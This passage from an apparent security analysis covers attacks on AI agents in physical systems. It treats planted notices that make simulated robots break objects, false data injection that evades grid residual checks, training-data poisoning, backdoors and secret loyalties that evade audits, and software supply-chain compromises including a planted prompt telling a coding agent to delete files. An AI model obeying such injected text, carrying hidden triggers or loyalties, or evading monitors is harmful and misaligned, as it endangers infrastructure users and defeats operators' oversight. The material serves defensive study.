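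In the first 80 attacks, all on a single robot, the robot carried out planted actions in 54. It failed its chore in 44 of those and completed it in the other ten. It resisted the attack and finished the chore in only six runs. In the remaining 20, it neither carried out the planted actions nor finished the chore. Some of the chore failures may have been unrelated to the attacks, because the robot completed even its easiest chore in only seven of ten runs without an attack.

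Planted notices worked less well for longer sabotage. The robot completed on average 63% of the actions when the goal was to break two objects, but 15% when it had to follow the four steps with the knife. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the system's structure. The notice reached the part of the software that chose the next action but not the part that made the overall plan, which kept steering the robot back to its chore. When the written task was altered instead, the change reached both parts, and the knife attack did better.

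Even when the robot returned to its chore after an attack, it sometimes could not finish it. In one task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. In 19 of 20 attacks, it broke the mug before putting it away, so it could then store only the plate and the bowl.

In a test with two robots, a notice that only the first could see led the second to carry out planted actions in all five runs. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test, this happened in three of five. A notice that only the second robot could see never affected the first. The researchers attribute this difference to the order of the text, saying that the model has chosen the first robot's action before it reaches the second robot's notice. This explanation is puzzling because their system gives the model both robots' observations before it writes any action. With five runs per condition, the one-way effect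 is better treated as an observation that still needs an explanation.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five runs. A more carefully written notice then got through in one of five attempts, through the robots' shared memory. In 13 of 30 attacks in the tests with several robots, the team finished its chore while also carrying out planted actions, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

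These numbers don't transfer to a factory. The experiments used one kitchen and GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, with no filters for malicious text. Almost every planted action that the model chose went ahead because nothing in the simulation could block it. In a hazardous plant, a safety instrumented system might block the equivalent command.

The wording of the notices affected how often the robot acted on them. A plain order to break the objects, posted in the surroundings, produced two of ten possible planted actions. A notice claiming that the objects were contaminated produced seven, as did a command written in the robot's own format. The notice that later got past the separate calls said that the egg was spreading salmonella to the food the robot was putting away. A robot that believed this would have had a good reason to break the egg, and caring more about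 food safety would have made it more likely to do so.

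## Feeding false measurements to a working controller

The notice about salmonella in the robot's kitchen worked by giving the robot a false belief. An attacker can do the same without language, as with the falsified tank gauge at the water utility. The agent stops the pump because the tank looks full, which would be the right action if the tank really were full.

False measurements are the clearest example of how an aligned model can be dangerous, because the model's goals, weights and software are all sound and only its facts are wrong. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that "move forward" is a safe command in open space and a catastrophic one near a cliff. An aligned robot could still drive over the cliff if it had false measurements of where the edge was.

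### How a control room estimates the state of a grid

Grid operators faced this problem long before anyone proposed giving them language models. They cannot measure everything, and every meter is slightly inaccurate, so their software combines the readings into a best guess about the whole grid. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified linear form, it starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

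Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, usually the voltage angles from which the software can calculate power flows. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each meter should read for any x. H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The last term, e, is measurement error.

The software chooses the estimate x̂ by least squares. It squares the difference between each actual reading and the reading that x̂ implies, gives more weight to accurate meters, and picks the x̂ with the smallest total.

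The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with those of nearby meters, which makes the residuals larger. The software raises an alarm when their combined size exceeds a threshold, which engineers set high enough that ordinary noise rarely triggers the alarm. The test also needs more meters than unknowns. If a line has only one meter, any reading fits perfectly because there is no other reading to check it against.

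### False readings that agree

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 100 megawatts (MW), and ignore noise. The least-squares estimate is then the average of the two readings.

| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Attacker adds 20 to A | 120 | 100 | 110 | +10 and −10 |
| Attacker adds 20 to both | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 and 0 |

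An attacker who changes one meter shifts the estimate by 10 MW and leaves residuals that can set off the alarm. Changing both meters by the same amount shifts the estimate twice as far without changing the residuals. The attacker could also hide an overload by subtracting 20 MW from both meters when the true flow is 120 MW.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any number of meters. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate, and let a be the list of amounts added to the readings. If a = Hc, the false readings are the ones the meters would show if the state really had changed by c. The estimate therefore moves by exactly c, and the new residuals are

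(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which are the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. In the two-meter example, H is a column of two ones and c is 20, so the attacker adds 20 to each reading.

Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which the linear model only approximates. Replacing Hx with the nonlinear function h(x) gives a similar attack, a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), which also leaves the residual unchanged, according to *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021).

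### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H and control enough of the right meters, and both are hard. H changes whenever the operator takes a line out of service, and usually only the control center has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations.

The number of meters can be small, though. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) used a standard test grid with 300 connection points, or buses, and 1,122 meters. By changing at most 27 meters, an attacker could introduce a chosen error into any one state variable. Four were enough if the attacker didn't mind which error resulted. The numbers are low because each meter's reading depends only on nearby parts of the grid. These figures apply when the attacker can choose which meters to compromise. An attacker who compromised meters at random needed 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of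 success.

In the 2009 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues warned of possible catastrophic consequences, but in the 2011 version they wrote that real-world constraints strictly limited the attacks, which did "not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

Some of those constraints are weaker now. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who did not know the grid's layout and could see only the sensors they had compromised. A neural network learned from past readings how power and voltage normally vary together, and produced false readings that roughly followed the same pattern. On the 300-bus test grid, these readings evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average, and a standard residual test 83% of the time. The averages cover four scenarios in which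 the attacker controlled 10, 30, 60 or 100% of the sensors, so they don't show how well an attacker who controlled only a few sensors would do.

Attackers may also have easier access than before. Rooftop and commercial solar units often report to the grid operator through their manufacturers' cloud services, which a substation's physical security doesn't protect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites research by the security company Forescout, which in 2025 disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in three major vendors' cloud platforms and inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Attackers could have used these vulnerabilities to take over whole fleets of inverters.

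### When the agent and its checker share the same data

Several recent designs for AI in power grids have an agent propose an action and a separate program check it against a simulation of the grid. The check catches an agent that reasons badly. But if the program relies on the same measurements as the agent, false data will mislead both.

Xia tested this on a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 26 solar systems. The operator caps how much power the solar systems may export, because too much would push the voltage past its limit of 5% above nominal. In each case, someone asked the operator to relax the caps for a few systems. Some requests were safe, while others would have raised the voltage to between 5.05% and 6.5% above nominal. The attacker could falsify everything the solar systems reported, but not the readings from other meters.

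Without an attack, the checking program would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests. With false data it approved 95% of them, even though it also ran residual tests. In a typical case, the attack changed no reported solar voltage by much more than half a percent. It worked because local grids have few meters, so the estimator had little to compare the solar systems' reports with.

These results hold whether a language model, a person or ordinary software makes the request, because the checking program receives only the request and the data. Xia deliberately placed the tested requests near the limit. An overvoltage of this size on one local grid is much less serious than a blackout, let alone a catastrophe.

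False inputs also don't always lead to unsafe actions. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studied a chain of three AI agents that forecast demand, estimated the grid's state and dispatched power. It inserted errors into the forecasts or state estimates in 257 simulated episodes, and only three of these led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatching agent's own mistakes. But nobody had selected the inserted errors to do damage, as an attacker would.

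### Meters the attacker cannot reach

If the operator protects one of the two meters in the example, the attacker can no longer change both, and any large change to the other causes an alarm. But the operator can't tell from the alarm which meter is wrong without knowing which one to trust. For a whole grid, the protected meters must be enough to determine the full state by themselves. That takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns, which means at least 300 of the 1,122 meters in the test grid. Even then, the attacker can introduce small errors that pass as ordinary noise.

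An operator can instead protect the individual decision, which needs fewer meters. Xia's version uses four smart meters near the solar systems in question. It adds the voltage rise that the simulation predicts to each meter's reading and rejects the request if the total exceeds the limit. Combined with a partial trial of the action, this check reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 95% to 3.1%, but also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the limit.

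The same four readings were much less useful when Xia fed them into the state estimator, which averaged them with the false data. The estimate typically moved only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth. When both methods were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, using the estimator led to approval of 32% of the unsafe ones, compared with 8% for the direct check.

Asking the solar systems to repeat their readings barely helped, because the attacker could give the same false answer twice. Widening the safety margin to stay 1% below the voltage limit also did badly, since it let through 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one.

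The check was less independent of the solar systems than it seemed, because its simulation calculated the predicted rise from the output they reported. An attacker could report that a system was already running near full power, making it seem that relaxing its limit would change little. This let 87% of unsafe requests in a new set of cases pass the check, even though the meter readings were accurate. Xia closed this gap by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set, but attacks aimed at the revised check still got 20% of unsafe requests through.

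### Plausibility checks and people

An operator can also look for readings that seem physically implausible, such as a tank that fills while its pump is off. Learned detectors extend this check to patterns that nobody has written as rules. Researchers often test them on data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against industrial controllers, describes the dataset as seven days of normal operation followed by four days under attack, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators.

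Such a detector can catch unusual readings, but a careful attacker tries to make false readings look normal, as in the simulated attack by Islam and colleagues. Old data is particularly convincing because it was once true. Bahi and Masrur's checker compares the agents' reports with the measurements and a simplified physical model of the grid, but it missed most messages that were outdated yet consistent. The Stuxnet worm also relied on old data, replaying recorded readings to hide its sabotage.

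Liu and colleagues noted in 2011 that experienced operators might spot anomalies that the software missed. Operators can use evidence from outside the system, for example by telephoning a substation or walking over to the tank. But an operator who only watches the control-room display sees the attacker's false data. Replacing operators with an AI agent also removes these outside checks, unless someone gives the agent another way to check.

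### Would a more capable model notice?

Xia also tested three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agent. They had tools for running the state estimator, predicting the effect of an action and reading smart meters. Nobody told them to check the estimate, but they read the meters in 89 to 100% of episodes. When the meters disagreed with the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or passed it to a person. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved all 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, while none of the models' decisions on those requests pushed the voltage over its limit.

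This is good evidence that a capable model can catch false data when it has trustworthy data to compare it with. The conditions were favourable, though, because the models could see a list of meters that the attacker could not tamper with, and the attacker did not adapt to their checks. The models' checking was also fragile. When the data included a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places.

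The models did worse when the operator's records were wrong. Power lines have three phases, carried on separate conductors, and in some cases the records listed a solar installation under the wrong phase. The operator uses the same records to interpret the smart meters, so an accurate reading could seem to confirm the mistake. Of 23 unsafe requests, Haiku let four cause a violation, Sonnet one and Opus none. When the prompt spelled out a checking procedure, the numbers became one, four and two respectively. The samples are too small to rank the models or to show that more capable ones do better.

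If an attacker falsifies enough measurements, the controller cannot detect the attack. Suppose the true flow in the two-meter example is 120 MW and the attacker lowers both readings to 100 MW. The controller receives the same data it would receive on a normal day with a flow of 100 MW. Without another source of information, it will make the same decision in both cases, however intelligent it is.

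A capable model could still prepare for this by choosing actions that would be safe in either case, but such caution can also block safe actions. In Xia's tests without an attack, the unsupervised models allowed only 68 to 76% of the additional solar export that would have been safe.

It could also test an action by carrying out part of it and watching the response. Xia tried this as the only check, and it still approved 94% of unsafe requests under attack. The trial revealed nothing wrong because the voltage rose by about as much as the simulation predicted, but the voltage had started higher than the falsified estimate showed.

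## Poisoned training and altered weights

In the attacks described so far, the model worked as its developer intended, but an attacker gave it bad text or numbers. An attacker can also change the model itself, during training or afterwards.

### Who can reach a model, and when

A developer first collects text, much of it from the public web, and pretrains a model on it by adjusting the weights until the model predicts the next token well. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings so that it answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. Finally, the developer stores the finished weights as a file and loads copies onto the servers that handle customers' requests. The table draws mainly on Banerjee and Aarne's account of who could interfere during this process.

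| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages and public code that the developer will copy | None, beyond the ability to publish online |
| Pretraining | Stored datasets, or the filters that remove bad data | A job at the developer, or a way into its network |
| Fine-tuning | Example conversations and ratings | Usually an insider or contractor, sometimes just a user whose ratings the developer reuses |
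| Storage | The file of weights | Permission to write to the store |
| Serving | The copy that is running, or its standing instructions | Control of the servers |
| Adaptation by others | A published copy of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download | The ability to republish a modified copy |

Anyone can publish poisoned pages on the web, but an outsider can't control or predict whether the developer will collect them, filter them out or train on them. An insider can study the filters first and write data that gets through. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the public web.

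Tampering directly with the weights is cruder. Setting weights to zero or adding random noise is easy to detect, because developers save copies throughout training and would see performance drop. A more worrying attack is to train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real one with it.

### What 250 documents can do

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to teach the model something the developer didn't intend. To create a backdoor, the attacker writes documents in which a rare trigger phrase is always followed by the unwanted behaviour. Training makes the model imitate its data, so it learns the connection. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

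Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it. That would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

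The implanted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

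Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Banerjee and Aarne take the pretraining result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the hundreds of billions or more in frontier models. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that commercial models undergo. They also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, requires more poisoned data. In a separate experiment,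 further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

A gibberish backdoor could let an attacker stop the water utility's agent from planning at a time of their choosing, but the staff would notice at once. A covert action is more dangerous, and *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates one in an open-weight agent. The agent was trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy was dated 2026 and included an extra command that sent login details to an outsider. The trained agent carried out that command only when the system date was 2026. An attacker who uses a date as the trigger doesn't need to send it to the agent, and every copy of the agent would start misbehaving at the same time.

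Attacks have also happened outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Developers can filter their training data, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker can still get 250 through by planting about 250,000. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, those 250,000 documents would make up only about three millionths of the text. The filter does force the attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents, and that many similar documents may be easier to notice than a few hundred.

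Some poisoned training data is hard for filters to detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned samples a language model failed to identify even when it had exact details of how the attack worked. With an "inductive" backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data, and the model learns both by generalising from other examples.

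### Looking for a trigger nobody has disclosed

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that deliberately planted backdoors survived standard safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour taught models to hide it better (recounted in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, 2026). Later work has improved defenders' prospects, mostly against simple backdoors.

Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, and a scanner from Microsoft uses this to detect backdoors. It gets a model to reproduce memorised examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these candidate triggers by how they affect the model's output and internal processing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though 13 is too few to show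 that false alarms are rare. The test covered backdoors with a fixed output, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes attackers moving in that direction, from rare or misspelled words to triggers based on sentence structure and style.

A defender may be able to investigate a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" in a special format. The top results from the paper's method were phrases about deploying software. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

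Researchers can also detect when a backdoor activates by using a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, such probes separated backdoored models' bad behaviour from their normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when the researchers had built the probes without knowing the trigger. Researchers don't yet know whether this works on a model trained to evade probes.

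*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors the training did not target. The effect appeared in three model families. The paper proposes that defenders plant their own backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. In an experiment, researchers can check whether this worked by trying the hidden trigger again, but a utility with a suspect model can't run that test because it doesn't know the trigger.

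### Secret loyalties

Most of these backdoors link a trigger to a fixed action. Some researchers also worry about secret loyalties, a more flexible kind of compromise. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) had earlier listed such loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

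Secret loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. A narrow loyalty might make a power grid's AI model give bad advice about a single substation when it sees a code word. A model with a broad loyalty would treat every task as a possible opportunity to act on it and would choose its own methods. Nobody has yet shown that a broad loyalty can be built with current methods, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists this as an open question. It also mentions that in July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended. This was undisclosed deference to one person, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted the behavior.

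Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models of three sizes a narrow secret loyalty by fine-tuning them to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and almost never for a different politician. Auditors could question the models but not look inside them. A set of standard tests found nothing unless the auditors knew which politician was involved, and even then the best test succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

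Checking the training data worked better, though the evidence is thin. Lamerton and Roger had a small language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset. In the least poisoned dataset (about 3%), the model gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned. They note that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

The loyalty also took much more data to install than a fixed-trigger backdoor. Its training file had about 60,000 conversations, whereas the backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents therefore doesn't show that an outsider could plant a loyalty with so little data.

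The essay *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they want into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met. The third could be met once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Company leaders and states are the most likely culprits, since they have or could obtain access to the training process.

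Giving a model a secret loyalty may be difficult. A model trained to favour one dictator might learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal the loyalty. Later training might remove the loyalty, so an attacker who intervenes early would also have to make the model resist correction. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* says the hard part is getting a model to adopt someone's interests as a goal through training data alone. Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels.

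The essay on secretly loyal AIs argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a hidden principal, so they can check each other's work. A company that catches the person responsible can fire them, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run. Auditors can also list plausible principals, perhaps 25 of high priority, and test for loyalty to each.

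That last argument looks weaker given Lamerton and Roger's results, since naming the right principal helped their auditors only a little. An attacker can also test a model against known audits before planting it, and may compromise the tools meant to catch it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

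### Guarding the file

After training, the weights should change only when someone authorises an update, so tampering becomes easier to detect. The developer can compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that they have the file the developer signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check on models in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, and requiring several people to approve each deployment. A utility that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can check the hash itself, but one that rents a model never sees the file and depends on the provider's checks.

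Hashes are much less useful during training because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Developers could record every step for an auditor to replay, but the records would be enormous, and training runs do not normally repeat exactly.

A valid signature shows only that the model file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. If poisoned training data had already put a backdoor in the model, the signature will still be valid.

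RAND's report on securing model weights, which is about theft, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A company could do well on that scale and still be open to alteration. A thief has to read the weights and get a very large file out of the network, whereas a saboteur has to write to the store or the server without needing to take anything out. Strict access control hinders both, but limits on outgoing data work only against theft. Hash checks work only against alteration, because theft leaves the original unchanged. Theft can also help a saboteur, since a stolen copy is a good starting point for a convincing replacement.

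### Misled or altered

Suppose the pump agent lets a tank run dry. If someone falsified the gauge, the utility is still running the model the developer tested, and its goal was still to keep water in the pipes. If someone swapped the weights, the developer tested a different model from the one now running. The developer may be right that its own model is aligned, but that is no evidence that the replacement is.

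If the training data was poisoned instead, the utility runs the same model that the developer tested. But the tests never included the trigger, so the developer's safety assurance is mistaken.

Whether an altered model is misaligned depends on the change. A model that produces gibberish after a trigger has a defect rather than a bad goal, and a sabotaged model may plan badly while still having good goals. A secretly loyal model has an aim that its legitimate principals would reject. In all of these cases, the utility can't conclude that the model is aligned from tests that were run on different weights or didn't include the trigger.

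The repair also depends on the type of attack. After a false reading or a planted instruction, the utility can correct the input and keep the model, although the same trick may work again. If the model was swapped, the utility needs to reload a verified copy. If the training data was poisoned, every verified copy, including the backups, contains the backdoor, so reloading one doesn't remove it.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by planting a backdoor and later sending the trigger in a maintenance ticket. The trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a filter that looks for orders to the agent might let it through. Training the agent to distrust strangers' instructions may not help either, because its response to the trigger is part of what it has learned to do.

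## Compromised software around the model

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to reach the programs around it. At the water utility, these include the library that sends the agent's requests to the model, the connectors that fetch tickets and tank levels, and the program that passes the agent's commands to the PLC. If compromised, that last program could change an "on" command to "off".

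A deployed system's supply chain is the data, weights, code, updates and services it is built from. Software with high privileges is an attractive target within it. A program that manages a network needs permission to log in to the machines on it, so whoever slips code into that program gets the same permission. The vendor then delivers the code to customers in a scheduled update. Their computers confirm the vendor's signature, and an administrator's account installs the update, often because security staff have told everyone to update promptly. One break-in at the vendor can reach all of its customers, including those with good defences.

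### NotPetya: an accounting update

In 2017 about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, an accounting program that connects to the country's tax systems. Investigators examined the vendor's servers with its consent, and Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) gives their account of the attack.

1. The attackers stole an administrator's login at the vendor.
2. They put a backdoor into three updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. In an ordinary program, a backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to send it commands. Each copy asked the update server for commands every two minutes and sent along the organisation's registration number, so the attackers knew whose computer it was on.
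3. On the morning of 27 June, they changed the server's settings so that it forwarded these requests to a computer of their own. That computer apparently replied with the destructive program now known as NotPetya.
4. Just over three hours later, they changed the settings back. Talos saw no newly infected organisations before or after that window.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, but CISA thought victims probably couldn't restore their files even with the key. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself, using stolen passwords and security holes in Windows.

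The Danish shipping company Maersk had the accounting program M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), NotPetya spread from there through Maersk's network in seven minutes and brought down its computers worldwide within about an hour. Seventeen port terminals around the world had trouble with cranes and entry gates. Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, took 13 days to restore its global applications, and put the cost at $350 million.

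The same report gives an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage, across at least 65 countries. A health system in Pennsylvania lost the computers it used for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). No court has yet tested the charges against the six men, whom the department identifies as Russian military intelligence officers.

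Nobody discovered the backdoor during the ten weeks before the attackers used it, and a patient attacker could have stayed hidden for longer. Talos notes that the attackers gave up access to most of Ukraine's businesses by using the backdoor so visibly, and suspects that they had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most.

### SolarWinds: a build server

US federal agencies widely used Orion, a SolarWinds program that monitors networks and manages the devices on them. The attackers who compromised it avoided drawing attention. They were in SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The US government identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

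SolarWinds never established how the attackers got in. Its report, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, lists the most likely routes as an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a deceptive message to staff. The attackers studied SolarWinds for at least nine months, and in October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to its Orion software without anyone noticing.

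They added it during the "build", the automated step that turns source code into a program customers can install. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a hidden program on the build server that checked every second whether an Orion build had started. If so, it replaced one source file with a doctored copy, then put the original back when the build finished. It first checked that the original was the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate. SolarWinds' stored source code never changed, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

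SolarWinds then signed the doctored program with its own certificate and posted it on its update site, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reported. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, then looked for security tools on the machine and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic.

Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June 2020. A security company found the first evidence in November, and the public learned of it in December, more than eight months after the first release.

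Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an affected version, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The attackers ignored most of the rest. An official counted nine federal agencies among those compromised.

The SolarWinds attackers mainly wanted to spy, though GAO points out that they could have used the same access far more destructively. The large difference in damage between SolarWinds and NotPetya came more from the attackers' goals than from their access.

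### XZ Utils: a helpful volunteer

The attackers who compromised M.E.Doc stole a login, and those who compromised Orion took over a build server. The XZ project's maintainer gave access to the person or group behind its backdoor, so they did not need to break in.

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as a hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack back to October 2021, when someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, followed by many useful ones. In 2022 other people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. He replied that he had health problems and that nobody was paying him. Someone most likely invented these people to pressure him, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on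 the internet.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. In February 2024, they hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data, which reviewers could not read as ordinary code. The script that activated it was in the release archives that Linux distributors download, but not in the public repository where people review changes. According to the Tukaani Project's *XZ backdoor*, the maintainer's statement, Jia Tan created and signed these archives.

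The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify SSH to work with a system component that loads XZ's code. The backdoor could therefore interfere with logins and let the attacker run any command on the server without an account. An administrator who carefully checked SSH's own code would have missed the backdoor.

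Using a stolen login leaves traces that a defender can look for, such as a connection from an unfamiliar address. Jia Tan left no such traces. As with the procurement agent that approved fraudulent payments, the logs would have shown an authorised account being used for routine work.

### How much of the discovery was luck

Debian added the backdoored release to its development version within two days, and Fedora shipped it in test versions. Andres Freund, a software developer who is not a security researcher, then noticed that logins on Debian development machines were using too much processor time. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors reported problems in XZ. He kept looking until he found the cause, and alerted the distributors on 28 March,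 33 days after the release.

Freund noticed the backdoor so early largely by luck. The slowdown came from how the backdoor searched the computer's memory when SSH started, and better code might have avoided it. The discovery also depended on Freund using an affected version and caring about a half-second delay.

In late February, another developer proposed a change, for unrelated reasons, that would have stopped the system component from loading XZ. A security researcher cited in the timeline speculated that this led the attackers to speed up their work.

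Luck played a smaller part in limiting the damage. Distributors add new software to test versions of their systems before stable ones, and Freund found that the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions. Because the source code was public, an outsider could trace a slow login to a particular file. The proposed change to the system component went through on 5 March and would apparently have defeated the attack in later versions even if Freund had noticed nothing.

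We can infer little from XZ about how often such attacks succeed, since a backdoor without the half-second delay might still be unknown. A backdoor that caused the same delay could be harder to notice in an AI agent's software, because a model often takes several seconds to answer and the time varies from one request to the next.

### The software that agents run on

Attackers have since used similar methods against AI tools. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. In July 2025 an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the editor extension's public source code, and Amazon released the altered extension to customers in version 1.84. The added code contained a prompt telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent would have acted with the programmer's permissions, including access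 to any cloud account the machine could log in to. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer systems changed. It cancelled the token and released a clean version.

In this attack, the outsider compromised the software supply chain to deliver a prompt injection, so the destructive part was a set of plain English instructions to a model. A well-trained model might have refused them.

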